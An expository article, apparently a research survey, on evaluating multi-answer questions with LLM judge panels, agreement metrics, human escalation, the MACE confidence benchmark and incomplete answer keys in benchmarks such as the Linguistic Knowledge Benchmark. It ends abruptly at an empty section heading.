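# Scoring questions with several valid answers: panels of language models, expert annotators and human review of uncertain items

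## What it takes to score a question with several right answers

A multi-answer question has more than one distinct correct answer. Users often ask language models such questions, and benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to test models, include them too. Most benchmarks have an answer key, a list of accepted answers, and a correct reply scores zero if the key omits it. Many evaluators therefore ask one or more language models to judge each reply, and some send doubtful replies to people. How well this works depends on the kind of question and on how one defines success.

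Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the example of a question from the NQ-Open benchmark, "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?" The answer key lists "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also correct. The usual scoring rule, exact match, ignores capitals, punctuation and articles but otherwise requires the reply to match an answer in the key, so it marks "Jicheng" wrong. A softer rule that gives partial credit for shared words also gives "Jicheng" no credit, because it has no words in common with "Peking".

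Exact match would also reject "Beijing was once called Peking", because the reply puts the key's answer inside a sentence. Better text matching can fix that error, but accepting "Jicheng" requires either knowledge of the city's history or a longer key.

### Four kinds of question

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, sort questions along two lines. One is whether the question says enough to fix what a valid answer would be. The other is whether the valid answers are finite in number, so that somebody could list them at least roughly, or infinite. Crossing the two gives four cells, each with an example from the paper:

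| | Finitely many valid answers | Infinitely many valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficiently specified** | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025." | "Write a poem about AI." |
| **Underspecified** | "Which continent is the most diverse?" | "Why do people lie?" |

To see how common such questions are, the three authors took 500 questions from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o classify each one using the typology. It labelled 288 as having several but countable valid answers and 89 as having infinitely many, so about 75% had more than one. It also labelled more than 75% as underspecified. These shares are probably too high. Under the labelling prompt, a question had multiple valid responses if different people could answer it differently, which includes questions people merely disagree about. The sample also included only questions of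 15 to 100 characters, which leaves little room for detail.

Kirsten and colleagues built the typology to measure how much of a set of valid answers a model ever produces. Scoring a single reply requires one more distinction, because "Name a Nobel Prize winner from 2025" and "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025" have the same finite set of valid answers but need to be marked differently. It therefore makes sense to separate questions that ask for any one member of a known set, questions that ask for the whole set, underspecified questions, and open tasks with unlimited valid answers. Across these types, a scorer may have to decide whether an answer is correct (validity), whether it is the same as one in the key or one already given in the reply (equivalence), and whether the reply includes everything required and nothing extra (completeness).

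**Any member of a set.** The scorer mainly has to judge whether each answer is valid. If the question asks for more than one member, the scorer must also check whether any of the answers are equivalent. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Name three cities in Europe". A reply of "Kyiv, Kiev and Oslo" names only two. The paper divides replies into eight classes. Three rank about equal at the top: replies that repeat the reference answer exactly, replies that put it in other words, and replies that give a completely different but equally good set of three cities, which the paper calls alternative-correct. Next comes a right answer with accurate extras, such as a note on where each city lies, then a partial answer with only two cities, then a right answer with something false added, such as a city outside Europe. Other wrong answers and contradictions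 come last. Evaluators may adapt the order of neighbouring classes to suit their purpose. Scorers who can only mark a reply valid or invalid have to choose where in this ranking to draw the line, and two who draw it in different places will disagree about the replies in between, such as partial answers, even if they know the same facts.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around exhaustive answer lists, scores each reply on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the listed items that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the key's items that the reply lists. Both count distinct items, so the scorer has to merge duplicates first. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a question asks for the planets of the Solar System and the reply lists all eight plus Pluto, recall is 8/8, precision is 8/9, and F1 is 16/17, or about 0.94. The benchmark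 also applies a strict classification, which labels this reply "correct with extraneous answers" rather than fully correct.

The answer key must also be complete, which is harder to establish for most sets than for the planets. *CMASS* (2026), a suite of tasks for search agents, accepts as evidence of completeness either a document that gives the full list or its size, or a check of every item in a fixed domain. If neither is available, it requires a recorded search that finds no further members and leaves no plausible candidate unresolved. The paper acknowledges that such a search doesn't prove the list complete.

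When a question is underspecified, the scorer must first decide which readings to allow. For example, whether "Africa" is a valid answer to the question about the most diverse continent depends on whether the asker meant languages, species or something else. One policy is to pass any reply that is right under some reasonable reading. A stricter policy is to pass such a reply only if it also specifies that reading. Neither is obviously correct, and two careful experts can disagree about which to use. Benchmark designers often avoid the problem. Gupta and colleagues filtered out ambiguous prompts, and the rules of *CMASS* require ambiguous questions to be sent back for repair.

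Open tasks, such as writing a poem about AI, have too many valid answers to list, so completeness no longer applies. A reply is valid if it meets the task's constraints, and replies are equivalent if they belong to the same class. For example, Kirsten and colleagues treat two proofs of the same theorem as one answer if they follow the same strategy, whatever the wording. Their judge received a file of known strategies and had to name the one each proof used. It was instructed to ignore whether the proof was correct, so it assessed only equivalence. The list of classes may also be incomplete. For the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, Wikipedia listed 12 proofs in January 2026, while the literature documents at least 200.

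### Judges, panels and people

A judge is a language model asked to decide whether an answer is valid, and its decision on one item is called a verdict. Kamalloo and colleagues used about the simplest prompt possible, which gave the judge the question, the answer from the key and the candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. Later prompts differ mostly in how strictly the judge must follow the key.

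*VisSearch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long visual searches, has a strict grading prompt. It tells the judge to accept an alternative answer only where the reference answer explicitly allows it, and to give no credit if a required list has a missing, wrong or extra item. "Jicheng" fails again under that prompt, even though the judge model may well be able to recognise it as correct. One of the grading prompts in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) is more generous. A match with any one reference answer is enough. If none matches, the judge uses a note of facts from Wikipedia to decide whether the answer is correct anyway, so "Jicheng" passes if the note covers it.

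In *TIMEWARP*, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Ishmam and Marino (2026) handle alternative answers outside the prompt. If a question has *n* acceptable answers, their program calls the judge *n* times, once per reference, and passes the reply if the judge accepts it in any call. When a reply must contain several items, they join the items into one reference and call the judge once.

A judge can also score replies without an answer key. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares judging with and without a key, starting from the intuition that matching a reply to a reference should be easier than checking it from scratch. The paper notes an exception when the task is to construct a graph with certain properties, since checking the properties can be simpler than working out whether the graph is the reference graph drawn differently.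 Questions with several right answers pose a more basic problem for matching, because a reply that differs from the one reference answer may still be correct. A judge with a short key therefore still needs its own knowledge of the subject and must be allowed to use it.

A panel is a group of judges whose verdicts on the same item are combined into one decision, usually by majority vote, in the hope that their mistakes cancel. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and two of the judges add cost without improving accuracy. The effective number of votes measures where a real panel falls between these extremes. It is the number of independent judges that would provide the same information as the panel.

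Evaluators test a judge or a panel by comparing its verdicts with human reference labels, which are verdicts on the same answers from people, preferably experts. Kamalloo and colleagues did this labelling themselves. Two annotators judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was in the answer key. They could use a search engine, and a third annotator settled disagreements. People are also involved later, through escalation, which means sending an item to a human reviewer instead of accepting the automatic verdict, for example because the panel split. The signal for escalation should be chosen carefully when a question has several right answers, because a model that gives a different correct answer each time can look unsure when it isn't.

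### Measuring agreement with the experts

A judge can accept an invalid answer (a false acceptance) or reject a valid one (a false rejection). Accepting "Canberra or Sydney" as the capital of Australia is a false acceptance. Ishmam and Marino describe a false rejection that they regard as borderline, in which a judge failed a reply because its three confirmation codes, though correct, were in a different order from the key.

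The simplest summary of a judge's performance is the percentage of its verdicts that match the experts' labels, but this can be very misleading. Suppose the experts consider 90 of 100 answers valid and 10 invalid. A judge that accepts every answer scores 90%, while a judge that checks them, passing 78 of the valid answers and failing 8 of the invalid ones, scores only 86%.

| | Accepts everything | Checks |
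|---|---|---|
| False acceptances (of 10 invalid answers) | 10 | 2 |
| False rejections (of 90 valid answers) | 0 | 12 |
| Agreement with the experts | 90% | 86% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |

The judge that accepts everything scores highest on plain agreement, although its verdicts carry no information. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on valid answers and the accuracy on invalid answers. This judge then scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

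Cohen's kappa gets there by another route. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them says "valid":

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, and kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect. The experts mark 90% of the answers valid and the indiscriminate judge marks all of them valid, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. The judge that checks marks 80% of the answers valid, so its chance agreement with the experts is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Its observed agreement is 0.86, which gives a kappa of (0.86 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.46.

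A known weakness of kappa is that it changes with the mix of valid and invalid answers. If the judge that checks keeps the same error rates but half of the answers are valid, its kappa rises from 0.46 to 0.67, while its balanced accuracy stays at 0.83. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe the extreme case, in which raters agree on most items but kappa is close to zero because nearly all items fall into one category. They recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 seems a poor choice for evaluating judges, because on the table above it gives a score of 0.89 to the judge that accepts everything.

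Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for the measure in their title because evaluators mostly want to compare two models by the share of valid answers each one gives. Suppose a judge passes a fraction *a* of valid answers and a fraction *b* of invalid ones. If the true share of valid answers is *x*, the judge reports a share of *ax* + *b*(1 − *x*). The reported gap between two models is then (*a* − *b*) times the true gap. For the judge that checks, *a* − *b* is 0.87 − 0.20 = 0.67, so a true gap of nine points is reported as about six. For the judge that accepts everything, *a* − *b* is zero, and every model gets the same score. Balanced accuracy is *a* − *b* on another scale, (*a* − *b* + 1)/2. The argument assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both models.

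Collot and colleagues also object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, which is irrelevant when the truth is known. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* makes the same distinction in medical statistics, between comparing a rater with a gold standard and comparing two raters when there is none. Expert labels are close to a gold standard when a question has one agreed set of answers. On underspecified questions they are more like a second opinion, so kappa is still reasonable to report, ideally alongside the kappa between two experts.

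### Why escalation needs two figures

Once people review some of the answers, none of these measures is enough. An evaluation also needs the escalation rate, which is the share of items sent to human reviewers, and the residual error, which is the share of final labels that are still wrong after review. It needs both because a scheme can do well on either one alone. A scheme that escalates every item leaves only the reviewers' own mistakes, but it saves no labour. If it escalates nothing, no reviewing time is needed and every error remains.

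Suppose a panel of three makes the same 14 errors in 100 answers as the checking judge. The panel splits on 20 answers, including 9 of the 14 errors. If reviewers who are always right score those 20, the escalation rate is 20% and the residual error is 5%. Sending them 20 random answers instead would leave about 11 errors, so a split is a useful sign that an answer may be scored wrongly. If the reviewers get 2 of the 20 split answers wrong, the residual error is 7%.

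Research on selective prediction, where a system may decline to answer, uses similar measures. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system accepts automatically (one minus the escalation rate) and selective accuracy as its accuracy on those cases. In the example, coverage is 80% and selective accuracy is 75/80, or about 94%. The denominator matters when comparing papers, because the same five errors are 6.25% of the accepted verdicts but 5% of all labels. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, describes the usual control, a threshold on the system's confidence. A stricter threshold lowers both the error rate among accepted cases and the coverage.

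*READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, traces this trade-off to Chow's rule for when to reject a case, but departs from that tradition by counting human review as part of the system under test. Residual error also covers human review, since a reviewer's mistake counts as much as a judge's, and it includes errors that no reviewer sees. In the example, all three judges agreed on five wrong verdicts, so a rule that escalates only split votes leaves those five uncorrected however good the reviewers are.

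## MACE: why varied correct answers look like uncertainty

People can't review every answer, so an evaluator needs a way to tell which ones are likely to be wrong. A common method is to ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. If 18 of 20 samples give the same answer, the confidence is 0.9. Researchers call this measure consistency. It assumes that a model will keep giving the same answer if it knows it and will vary its answers if it is guessing. That is reasonable for questions with one right answer, but when a question has several, a model that knows them may alternate among them.

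*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions about headache drugs. The first is "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol for headaches?" Of 20 samples, 18 are correct, all 18 name acetaminophen, and the confidence is 0.9. The second asks for an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Again 18 of 20 samples are correct, but 6 name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen. The paper gives the confidence as 0.3, acetaminophen's share of the samples. The usual method takes the share of the most common answer, ibuprofen, which is 0.6.

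Either way, confidence falls well below 0.9, even though the model is right just as often. A model that named ibuprofen 12 times and gave wrong answers the other 8 times would also score 0.6.

### How the benchmark works

To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues built MACE (Multi-Answer Confidence Estimation), a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions. It covers six domains: award winners, holders of political office, administrative regions, types of number such as primes, rivers, and languages. Each domain has 500 questions with one correct answer and 500 each with two, four and six.

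Every question asks for any one member of a set. A typical question asks for a person who received a particular award between two years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without otherwise changing the wording. For questions about rivers and languages, the researchers add correct answers by naming up to three rivers or languages in one question.

A program can calculate complete answer lists for the questions about numbers. For the other five domains, the team took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and filtered out 92.4% of the subjects (such as an award or a river) because they were obscure or their records looked incomplete. Ten domain experts then checked the rest, filled gaps in the lists and removed another 19.05%, which cut the total from 2,546 subjects to 2,061. Two annotators reviewed each domain independently, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was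 0.94. Finally, the team rechecked random samples until they found no errors in a round.

The kappa is high, but both annotators could have missed the same omission because they checked entries against the same Wikidata records. The risk is probably small for office holders. It is larger for questions about where native speakers "predominantly" spoke a language, since people can reasonably disagree about which countries count.

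The researchers tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on nine models. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer matched one in the key and whether two answers meant the same thing. They checked 300 of these decisions by hand and reported a kappa of 0.92.

### Accuracy rises while confidence falls

The paper's main results are for Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters:

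| Correct answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Average consistency (%) | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |

Confidence is about three points above accuracy on questions with one correct answer, and about 26 points below it on questions with six. Accuracy probably rises because there are more ways to be right, and the same variety lowers agreement.

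Real question sets mix questions with one correct answer and questions with several, so a correct answer to a six-answer question can get less confidence than a wrong answer to a one-answer question. Lowering the confidence threshold would work if every question had six correct answers, but it can't fix this ordering. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. On the 0 to 100 scale that Wang and colleagues use, 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking. Consistency scores 80.2 on the one-answer questions and 75.3 on the full mixture, so it is less useful on the mixture but still far better than chance.

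Measures based on a single answer have the same problem. The paper's perplexity-based confidence score, computed from the probabilities of an answer's tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), falls from 77.6 to 71.0 as the number of correct answers goes from one to six. This is because a model can divide its probability among the correct answers. Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, so a model asked for one winner may divide its probability between "Martin" and "Frederick" at the first token. The entropy (spread) of Llama-3.1-70B's first-token probabilities rises from 1.22 on one-answer questions to 1.68 on six-answer questions.

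### Why larger models lose more confidence

Consistency falls by 15.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B between questions with one correct answer and questions with six, but by only 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute this to larger models knowing more of the correct answers, which gives them more to alternate among. A small model that knows only one of six winners will keep naming that person.

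The drop is also larger for bigger models within the other families. GPT-4o drops 17.5 points and GPT-4o-mini 3.6, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 drops 5.6 and the 7-billion-parameter version 1.2. But size can't be the only factor, because the largest Qwen model drops no more than the smallest Llama.

The researchers also tested the explanation directly. They grouped each model's samples by meaning and counted the groups with a non-negligible probability, a measure they called knowledge coverage. For most models, higher coverage correlates with lower consistency. This only weakly supports the explanation because the count includes wrong answers. For GPT-4o, the correlation is strongest on one-answer questions (−0.82), where extra groups can't be extra correct answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation is near zero on six-answer questions (−0.06), where the explanation should matter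 most. Knowledge of more answers is still the most likely cause, but a better test would count only the correct groups.

### Asking a model to check a given answer

Some of the 15 methods add a second step. After the model has answered, the researchers show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. Confidence is then either the share of "True" responses over repeated runs or the probability the model gives to the word "True". In one variant the model also sees a list of other candidate answers. The results for Llama-3.1-70B are:

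| Method | Confidence, 1 correct answer | Confidence, 6 correct answers | AUROC, 1 correct answer | AUROC, full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 51.3 | 35.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| Check, share of "True" | 79.3 | 75.5 | 68.1 | 63.5 |
| Check, probability of "True" | 79.2 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 66.7 |
| Check with candidates, probability of "True" | 88.1 | 87.8 | 76.0 | 71.1 |

Average confidence changes much less under these checks because a model can decide whether Perl won the prize without choosing between Perl and Reines. However, the checks separate right from wrong answers less well than consistency does, and stable averages don't guarantee a stable ranking. The AUROC for the probability of "True" falls by 6.2 points between the one-answer questions and the mixture, compared with 4.9 points for consistency.

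The checks may do badly partly because each model is checking its own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds no clear difference between the confidence models give to their own correct and incorrect answers. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from a user and as high as 60% when it came from the model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds a small gap, with an average stated confidence of 0.913 for a model's own correct answers and 0.813 for its wrong ones. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the reference answer. That looks like a lack of knowledge as well as a bias towards its own answers, since a model that doesn't know the correct answer may not recognise it.

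Checking sometimes works better than consistency. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the probability of "True" has an AUROC of 77.0 on the mixture, against 71.3 for consistency. MACE gives little evidence about how well a stronger model, or one with an answer key, would check the same answers.

### Semantic Confidence Aggregation

Wang and colleagues propose a different fix, Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA), which adds up the probabilities of several answers instead of relying on the most common one. It starts by sampling 20 answers and grouping them by meaning. Each group *C* gets a score, and the confidence is the sum of all group scores above a threshold τ:

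*P*(*C*) = Σ *p*(*s*), over the samples *s* in *C*

Confidence = Σ *P*(*C*), over the groups with *P*(*C*) > τ

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of sample *s*. The threshold is meant to drop answers that came up by chance, but it makes almost no difference. With τ set to zero, the grouping has no effect either, and confidence is the sum of the 20 sample probabilities.

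On the full mixture with Llama-3.1-70B, SCA has an AUROC of 76.7, against 75.3 for consistency. It also beats consistency by 0.8 to 2.6 points on the other five models the researchers tested.

These gains are small, perhaps because SCA also gives a lower score when correct answers are split. Suppose the model always words each drug name the same way, with a probability equal to that name's share of the samples. The correct answers to the Tylenol question then contribute 18 × 0.9 = 16.2, while those to the second question contribute 6 × 0.3 + 12 × 0.6 = 9.0. (The total can exceed 1 because repeated answers count each time.) If ibuprofen were a wrong answer, the same 18 samples would still contribute 9.0.

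The improvement may come mainly from token probabilities, which are more precise than a count out of 20. On all four Qwen models, SCA's lead over consistency is at least as large on one-answer questions as on the mixture. On the two Llama models, the lead is larger on the mixture, so aggregation may help a little there.

SCA also produces one score per question, so a right and a wrong reply to the same question get the same confidence. It needs token probabilities as well, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that commercial services often don't provide them.

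No formula that uses only the spread of a model's answers can fully solve the problem, as Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty*. Suppose a model spreads its answers over *K* possibilities, such as several drugs for type 2 diabetes. The true distribution of answers might match the model's exactly, or the only right answer might be the one the model gives least often. The paper measures the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is zero in the first case and at least log *K* in the second. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two.

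In experiments on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, Tomov and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely answers spread after grouping by meaning. It scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on a measure similar to AUROC for questions with one answer, but between 0.52 and 0.59 for a set of multi-answer questions. Using several models didn't help, as a measure of disagreement among three different models also fell, from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, the level of chance.

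MACE shows a much milder decline, probably because it measures something else. Tomov and colleagues estimate the true distribution from how often each answer appears in Wikipedia, so a model that always recommends metformin for diabetes is in error, even though metformin is a valid answer. The right-or-wrong standard in MACE is more relevant for scoring replies.

### Using what is known about the question

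One way to avoid the problem is to ask for the whole set of answers, since a model that knows them all should give the same list each time. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, tested this on 2,042 questions. The average AUROC for consistency was 78.7 on comparable single-answer questions and 78.1 on the multi-answer ones. The method only works when the set is short enough to list, and mixing the two kinds of question can still lower the AUROC. For GPT-4, it was above 80 on each kind separately but 73.3 on both together.

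For underspecified questions, *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) measures how varied a question's possible meanings are, rather than its answers. A model lists the meanings, such as whether "The Office" is the British or the American series. This detects ambiguous questions slightly better than comparing answers does, with an average AUROC of 63.3 against 60.9. The method doesn't cover fully specified questions with several valid answers, which is the kind MACE contains.

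Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, use ambiguity to decide how to interpret a confidence score. They found that six uncertainty measures predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on questions with several plausible answers. They then trained one error predictor for each kind of question and used a third model to estimate which kind a question was. This improved error prediction across the datasets they tried. An evaluator with a good answer key could more simply set a separate confidence threshold for each number of listed answers.

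### What newer models change

All nine models in the MACE tests date from 2024. No published test seems to have repeated the comparison between questions with one, two, four and six correct answers on the leading models of 2026. Staliūnaitė and colleagues included the newer Qwen3-14B, but with its reasoning mode off.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with reasoning on and off. On questions with no fixed list of options, reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. Reasoning models might therefore alternate less among correct answers, so their confidence might drop less. But they also repeat their mistakes more, which makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Althoubi also found that a higher probability for an answer can predict correctness with reasoning off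 and error with reasoning on, which would be a serious problem for SCA.

Agreement can be misleading even on questions with only one correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a case in which, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### Two kinds of disagreement

An evaluator who wants to escalate doubtful items can look for disagreement among the answers that models generate or among judges' verdicts on a single answer. These are different signals when a question has several valid answers. For example, one model may answer "acetaminophen" and another "ibuprofen," but two judges who each see "ibuprofen" can both accept it.

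Suppose an evaluator sends every reply with a consistency below 0.7 to human reviewers. In the headache example, they receive all 20 replies to the second question and find 18 correct. The questions with the largest number of valid answers will tend to fill the review queue, especially if the model knows those answers well. But if a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times, its consistency is 1.0, so no reviewer sees those replies.

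Routing by verdicts avoids the first of these problems. The evaluator shows each reply to a panel and escalates it if the judges disagree. The Trust or Escalate method instead escalates a reply if a judge's confidence in its verdict falls below a threshold. Either way, a correct reply isn't sent for review just because other correct replies exist. However, the weak results for self-checking in MACE suggest that verdicts can also be poor.

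The prompt also has to keep the two signals separate. If each judge first writes its own answer and accepts the reply only when it matches, one judge may write "acetaminophen" and reject "ibuprofen" while another writes "ibuprofen" and accepts it. The panel then disagrees about a correct reply, which goes to a person for review unnecessarily. Asking each judge directly whether ibuprofen is a valid answer avoids this.

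## Answer keys that leave out valid answers: the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark and Chronologic

In many benchmarks, a judge only checks whether an answer matches the answer key. Even a judge that makes no mistakes in matching will reject every valid answer that the key omits. Using a panel of judges doesn't help, because they all work from the same key.

### Three judges and an incomplete key

Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, which tests whether language models know the facts about a language that teachers need to teach young children to read. The benchmark has 135 questions about Kiswahili, drawn mostly from Kenyan teaching materials, and 137 about English, drawn from British ones. All the questions are written in English. Some are multiple choice, and the rest ask for an answer of one to three words.

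A panel of three models scores the short answers: Google's Gemini-3.6 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each judge gives a verdict and a written justification, and the majority decides. The prompt tells the judges to ignore differences in capital letters, hyphens and spacing but to reject any synonym that isn't in the key.

All three judges gave the same verdict on 97.0% of the Kiswahili short answers and 92.1% of the English ones. Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for Kiswahili and from 0.77 to 0.90 for English. These figures measure only how consistently the judges applied the key. The researchers didn't compare the verdicts with human ones.

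During development, the team noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym and failing, because the key didn't include it. The judges had followed their instructions to reject synonyms, so the fault lay in the key. Such gaps were likely because the team had used a language model to draft the questions and keys from textbooks and curricula, and had prompted it to include variants in spelling, spacing and hyphenation, but "not synonyms or paraphrases".

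The paper doesn't list the missing answers, but a question from its public sample shows how an answer key could leave out a valid one. The question asks for the Swahili term for the negated form of a verb, and the only accepted answer is "ukanusho". If some teachers use another term, an answer with that term scores zero, no matter how many judges read it.

Experts added some of the missing answers. For Kiswahili, a specialist in teaching methods read 150 candidate questions, dropped 12 and corrected 9. An early-literacy expert who is a native speaker then read the remaining 138, dropped 3 and edited 10, mainly to add valid answers to the key. So several keys were still incomplete after the first review. Only one person, a native speaker, reviewed the 140 English questions, dropping 3 and rewriting 7. Nearly all the English corrections were to labels, such as which reading skill a question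 belongs to. The English keys may have been more complete, or a second reviewer might have found missing answers there too.

Even one valid answer missing from the key can affect the ranking near the top. In English, Grok-4.6 scored 99.27% and Grok-4.5 scored 98.54%, a difference of one question in 137.

Repairing a key also saves experts from making the same decision repeatedly, as they would if they reviewed replies individually. The team tested 121 models in Kiswahili, so accepting one synonym could correct dozens of verdicts and would apply to every model tested later. The difficulty is knowing which keys to check.

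### Finding faulty questions from patterns in the scores

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method of looking for faulty questions. The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Each cell contains 1 if the benchmark marked the model's answer right and 0 if it marked the answer wrong.

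The method assumes that a model's total score captures everything the benchmark reveals about its ability. The paper shows that, if a model's results on different questions are independent once its ability is known, this leads to the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing:

*P*(model *i* answers question *j* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. A more able model is more likely to answer any given question correctly, so models that get one question right should also tend to do well on the others. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the question may be faulty.

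Truong and colleagues use three statistics to detect this. The item-total correlation compares the models' scores on one question with their total scores. The tetrachoric correlation compares two questions, treating each right or wrong result as a hidden continuous quantity that falls above or below a threshold. The researchers average a question's tetrachoric correlations with all the others. The scalability coefficient is the sum of a question's covariances with all the others, divided by the variation expected from chance. None of the three should be negative if the assumption holds.

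A small example shows how a missing synonym can produce a negative value. Suppose six models have overall scores from 90% down to 40%:

| Overall score | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | Item-total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a complete key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Question whose key lacks a synonym | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.41 |

In the last row, the three strongest models give a valid technical term that the key omits, two weaker models give the everyday word in the key, and the weakest model gives a wrong answer.

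The team first tried the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems in which earlier annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions as faulty. With each of the three statistics, the team found these questions faster than with two simpler measures of disagreement among models. But each statistic missed some faulty questions, and the three flagged different questions.

The researchers then used the tetrachoric correlation to select the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, a native Thai speaker checked those from a set of Thai exams, and a psychologist who specialises in maths assessment checked the maths questions. One of AIR-Bench's original authors reviewed the questions from that safety benchmark. For general science and a mix of five academic subjects, the team relied on public sources such as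 Wikipedia.

On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) were faulty. On GSM8K, the reviewer also found 16 faulty questions that earlier annotators had missed. The 84% is hard to interpret without knowing how many faults a random selection would contain. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, people judged about 30 faulty, so random selection would have found quite a few there. The reviewers of the nine benchmarks looked only at flagged questions, so the number of faults among the others is unknown.

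### What the reviewers found

Truong and colleagues divide faults into ambiguous questions, incorrect keys and grading issues, all of which can deny credit to valid answers. One medical question asks for the second most common infection that patients catch in hospital, but the ranking depends on the place and year. A multiple-choice question asks for the factors of 36 − 9*x*². The key accepts only 9(2 − *x*)(2 + *x*), although (6 − 3*x*)(6 + 3*x*) and (−3*x* + 6)(3*x* + 6) also multiply out to the same expression. In a GSM8K problem about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

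Adding answers to the key would fix the first two. The third needs a clearer question, and some cases need a decision about what the benchmark should reward. One Thai exam question describes a doctor who is running to an emergency when the national anthem begins and people are expected to stand still. The answer in the key is to keep running, but by a route where nobody will see. The reviewer thought that taking the quickest route was morally better and that the key reflected the examiners' emphasis on outward conformity.

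Many of the other faults didn't involve missing answers. Some questions referred to a photograph that models didn't receive, and some keys contained arithmetic errors. The paper doesn't give the share of each type of fault among the flagged questions, so the 84% doesn't measure how well the method finds incomplete keys specifically.

To save reviewers' time, Truong and colleagues also tried having a language model check questions first. They gave OpenAI's o1 each question, its answer key and several models' graded replies. They instructed o1 to solve the problem, look for other possible readings and then look for wrongly graded replies. If it flagged a question as faulty, it had to name the type of fault and give a short reason for a person to verify.

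The researchers tested this on the first 100 GSM8K questions and reported a precision of 98%, meaning that 98% of the questions o1 called faulty really were. The 98% may instead be accuracy over all 100 questions, because with about 30 faulty questions in the sample, a single false alarm would lower precision to 97%.

About 28 of the 30 faults were grading issues, one was an ambiguous question and one was an incorrect key. In its summary of the study, Stanford AI Lab describes the first pass as particularly efficient for finding grading issues, and the test supports that. But recognising that "15.0" equals "15" is much easier than knowing that a technical term has a second accepted name, and the test provides almost no evidence about the harder task.

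### Measuring the two errors separately

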